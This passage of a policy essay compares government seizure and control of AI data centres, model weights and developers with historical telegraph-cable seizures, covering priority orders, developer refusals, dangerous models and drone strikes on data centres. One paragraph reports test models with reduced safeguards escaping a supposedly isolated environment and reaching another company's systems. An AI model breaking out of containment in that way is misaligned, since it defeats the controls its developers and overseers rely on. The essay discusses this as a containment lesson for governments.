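Police could occupy a data centre as easily as a cable office. Kahn (2026) notes in Fortune that the cloud sounds abstract but "those data centers have an address". However, a cable company could not send a message without its landing station, whereas a developer can run the same model at another site. Anthropic would lose a great deal of capacity if the government took its New Carlisle data centre, but Claude would keep running elsewhere.

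Cutting off a site's power would be cruder, closer to cutting a cable than to running a landing station. It would stop every job there, including work for customers uninvolved in the dispute. A site with its own generators could keep running for longer.

A computing site could fall far behind newer ones while a government held it, whereas the cables that Burleson gave back in 1919 were as useful as when he took them. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the computing power of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips to that of 760,000 by late May 2026. If the trend continued for another year, the record would grow about 3.3-fold. A government that held the largest site for that year, as long as the United States held its telephones, and added nothing to it would return a site with less than a third of the new leader's computing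 power.

A cable system has nothing equivalent to a model's weights. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are 2.8 trillion numbers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Stored at one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A state could copy the weights without interrupting the model's service, but seizing a copy would not stop the developer, or a thief, from using another one.

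Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with its own copy of the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policies, finances or staff. The Pentagon already had part of this independence with Claude, because Anthropic could not shut down a model after deployment. The independence would fade as the copy aged, because the government would need the developer or a rival to supply a better model.

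Grogan recommends open-weight models for this purpose and thinks they have caught up with the leading closed ones, but tests from July 2026 do not support that claim for hacking. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software. It never gained the ability to run arbitrary programs on the target, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20 of the tasks.

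Software is as easy to copy as weights, but engineers have to keep it working. They spread a large model across thousands of chips, replace failed parts and update the classifiers that screen requests. The British Post Office in 1915 and Burleson in 1918 both relied on the cable companies' staff. A government could do the same with an AI company if enough of its staff agreed to stay.

After a government takeover, an AI company's researchers could resign. They might have offers from several developers at home and abroad, whereas a skilled cable electrician had few other employers. The government's own security rules could drive people out too. The June 2026 export order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its two newest models, and a government that took over a laboratory for its staff and applied the same rule would lose some of them.

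The company's computers that receive customers' requests are the closest match to a landing station, because the requests must be readable for the model to answer them. Officials could order the company to store requests, hand them over or refuse certain kinds. A classifier like the one Anthropic trained in June 2026 can screen requests without human censors. Censorship would probably again be the cheapest way to control a private network, but customers could avoid it by switching to another developer or running an open-weight model on their own machines.

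All of this assumes that the machines are in the country whose government wants to take them over. Epoch lists a large site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI is to use. The site is due to have the equivalent of 250,000 H100 chips in December 2026 and two million by 2028. American officials could give OpenAI orders about its model, but they would need the Emirati government's help to take over the site. Burleson had the same difficulty with the British and Canadian ends of the Atlantic cables.

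### When the government wants priority on compute

Suppose the United States is at war and the Pentagon wants a fifth of Amazon's New Carlisle data center for three months to run Claude for its intelligence analysts. That is about 207 megawatts, a quarter of San Diego's average electricity demand. Officials would first try to buy the capacity. If Amazon had already promised it to others, the president could issue a priority order under the Defense Production Act.

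Rozenshtein regards this as the most settled part of the Act, because the government only gets priority over other customers for something the company already sells. The order could go to Amazon for the machines or to Anthropic for access to Claude. An order to Amazon might displace Anthropic's training runs, but if Anthropic received the order, it could choose which of its work to delay.

The president might also have to show that compute was scarce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the statute applies this test to control of the general civilian market, so a single order might not have to meet it. The test would not be hard to meet in 2026, when AI chips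 were in short supply.

When the three months ended, Amazon would go back to serving its customers in the usual order, and the government would have nothing to return. Cable companies similarly carried official telegrams first, though usually because they had agreed to do so in return for a subsidy or licence.

A developer could lose more from a government order than a cable company did. A merchant whose telegram was delayed might miss a sale, but the cable company kept its market position. A developer can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, but a three-month pause would last almost half the time it takes the largest computing sites to double in size, and a competitor that received no order would gain those three months.

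Taking possession of the data centre would be much harder legally. The original 1950 Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. Section 606 of the Communications Act still covers wire networks in wartime, but it is doubtful whether a data centre would count as one. A president who wanted to run New Carlisle would be safer asking Congress for a new law, as Wilson did in 1918.

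Even the priority power has an expiry date. Most of the Defense Production Act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would have extended it as part of a temporary funding bill. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the funding bill became law in early September and runs to 11 December, so the Act probably now expires then too. In October the administration was still relying on the Act and planned to use its funds to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

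In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president can declare a national emergency himself, so the bill would do more to make him act publicly than to limit what he can do.

### When the developer refuses a use

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is a real example of the next kind of crisis. A developer can forbid a use in the contract, block it with a classifier outside the model, or train the model to refuse. A government that wanted that use would have to remove each barrier the developer had put in place.

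The contract is the easiest to change. Besides priority orders, the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for defence. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favours the government, though presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Anthropic could answer that Claude without its limits is a different product, one it does not sell. The Act does not clearly let the president demand a product that a company does not make, and the Supreme Court has recently been wary of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws.

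Because wilful refusal is a crime, Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary block, which it might get within days. The Commercial Cable Company did something similar in 1918, but it could do little once Burleson had chosen the managers. Officials could similarly remove a classifier by giving orders to the people who ran it.

Unlike the first two, the third barrier is inside the model. A copper wire carried any message an operator sent, but a model that its developer has trained to refuse a task will still refuse it after a government seizes the weights. The government would have to retrain the model itself or order the company to do it.

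An order to retrain a model looks more like a demand for a new product. The government could point out that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology. It could also point out that Congress wrote the Act to compel companies, whereas the FBI had only an old general law about court orders when it tried to make Apple unlock phones. Rozenshtein still doubts that the courts would accept the argument.

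If the government had the weights, it could train them further on examples of the behaviour it wanted. This costs far less than building a model from scratch and can remove many refusals. But it would still need compute and skilled people, and the retrained model might be less useful. Amodei objected that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and training it to accept that work would not make it reliable enough.

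Up to the point of retraining, this crisis closely resembles cable practice. The state wants a service that an owner will not provide, and it tries to change the terms or the management. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

### When the model itself is the danger

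In the last example, a developer discovers during testing that its new model can break into the control systems of power grids, and the government wants to make sure that nobody uses it. Officials would have to do several things, roughly in this order:

1. Find out. They would depend on the developer to tell them, unless they had evaluators inside the company. A cable ship off the coast was hard to hide, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.
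2. Stop the service. Anthropic did this within hours in June 2026. An order to close a cable office would have worked in much the same way.
3. Account for every copy. The weights might be on the developer's machines, in backups, with cloud companies in several countries and on the government's own networks. If the Pentagon had a copy, only the Pentagon could switch it off.
4. Guard the copies that remained, since the government might want to keep one to study the danger or build defences.
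5. Stop others from making the same thing. A competitor with enough compute might reach the same ability within months, so the government would have to restrict companies that had done nothing wrong. It would have no authority over many foreign ones.

Only the second step has a precedent in the history of the cables. When the *Alert* cut Germany's Channel cables in 1914, each cut line was unusable until a ship repaired it, and there was no copy of the cable to send messages through.

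The release of Kimi K3 illustrates the limits of government power over a model. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testers reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Neither government could order Moonshot, a Chinese company, to delay publication. China's government had authority over Moonshot, but it could not have recalled the weights once other people had downloaded them.

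A model can also do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models escaped it and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular claim that the models went rogue, because OpenAI had told them to find ways through computer systems and had not reliably enforced any limits. They conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how companies contain and deploy models. If they are right, officials would need to supervise the developer's testing, long before there was any service to license or censor.

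Governments worried that an enemy might use a cable, that a foreign company might read their messages, or that someone might cut a line they needed. They did not think a working cable was dangerous regardless of who held it, so taking possession of one fully resolved some of these fears. If a model were dangerous regardless of who held it, taking it over would make a government responsible for the danger without removing it.

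The comparison with cables holds better where the danger comes from customers. British censors feared what people might send, much as the Commerce Department feared what users might do with Fable 5. A better filter was enough to end the June dispute, but a filter does not protect against a stolen copy, because a thief would run the model without it.

### Data centres as targets in the Gulf war

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It also cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

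Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from fighting the fires caused more damage, according to Fortune (2026). About 60 of its cloud services in the region failed or slowed (The Record, *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*). The affected customers included banks and payment companies. The U.S. military used AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its work.

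In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). That week Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes permanent losses in Bahrain too. Amazon told customers to move elsewhere, and the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

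Like cutting a cable, the strikes were meant to deprive an enemy and its partners of a service, but they did a different kind of damage. In 1898 the Eastern Extension company repaired both its Manila cables for less than £1,000. A cable stored nothing, so customers lost only the messages they could not send until it was repaired. A data centre also stores its customers' records, so customers without a copy elsewhere lost their data for good, while the others lost service for a while.

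A developer would normally keep several copies of a model's weights, so a strike on one site would destroy chips and interrupt work but leave the model intact. The same ease of copying makes a dangerous model hard to stop. An enemy that wanted to hurt an AI company would do better to attack its chips and power supply, which take months or years to replace.

Cables also remain a target, because users reach distant data centres through them. *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) models cuts to today's fibre-optic cables. Losing any single cable does almost no harm, because traffic takes another route. But cutting 15 in the English Channel, or 15 off the US East Coast, would disrupt 20 to 25 per cent of the world's data flows. About 70 ships worldwide can repair cables, and only about 20 specialise in it. These ships may be unable to work in a war zone.

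The Committee of Imperial Defence reached a similar conclusion in 1911, when it found that Britain, with its many cable routes, was much harder to isolate than South Africa. Having many routes still protects a country. A government that relied on one or two very large AI sites would be closer to South Africa's position, particularly if those sites were abroad and within range of an enemy's drones.

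American companies might get no compensation for such damage. Iran could cite the 1923 award on the Manila cables and argue that Amazon was serving the U.S. military. But the tribunal ruled on the cutting of a cable and did not consider attacks on buildings that held the records of banks and other civilian businesses.

### Does the comparison mislead?

A sceptic would object that the cable record makes control of AI look easier and more temporary than it would be. A cable carried other people's messages between two fixed points and worked the same way for decades, so holding the shore end was enough to control it. Governments could therefore settle for censorship, and the United States could return the cables it had taken over within six months, in working order.

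A government that took over an AI company could not undo the takeover as neatly as it could with a cable. It might return the buildings and the shares, but it would probably still have a copy of the weights. Some of the best staff would have left, and competitors would have moved ahead. An official who drew lessons from the cables might start a takeover too lightly, believing it reversible, or rely on filters while somebody stole the model, believing that censorship is usually enough.

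This objection is right about the technology, and it is decisive when the model itself is the danger. It is weaker when a government wants priority or a service the company has refused to provide, because those disputes depend mainly on law and bargaining power. The presidents of American cable companies gave way to the Army in 1898, as Anthropic did to the Commerce Department in June 2026, and neither episode depended on how the technology worked.

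Writers on AI more often use the nuclear comparison, which has the opposite weakness. States feared the bomb, so its history includes inspections and limits on who may build one. But they made the weapons for themselves, so that history offers little guidance on a product that hundreds of millions of people buy from private companies.

Neither history includes a government that wanted and feared the same private product at once. Britain could cut Germany's cables and protect its own because the threatening cables were separate from the useful ones. In 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and less than four months later the Commerce Department treated a newer Claude model as too risky for foreigners to use.
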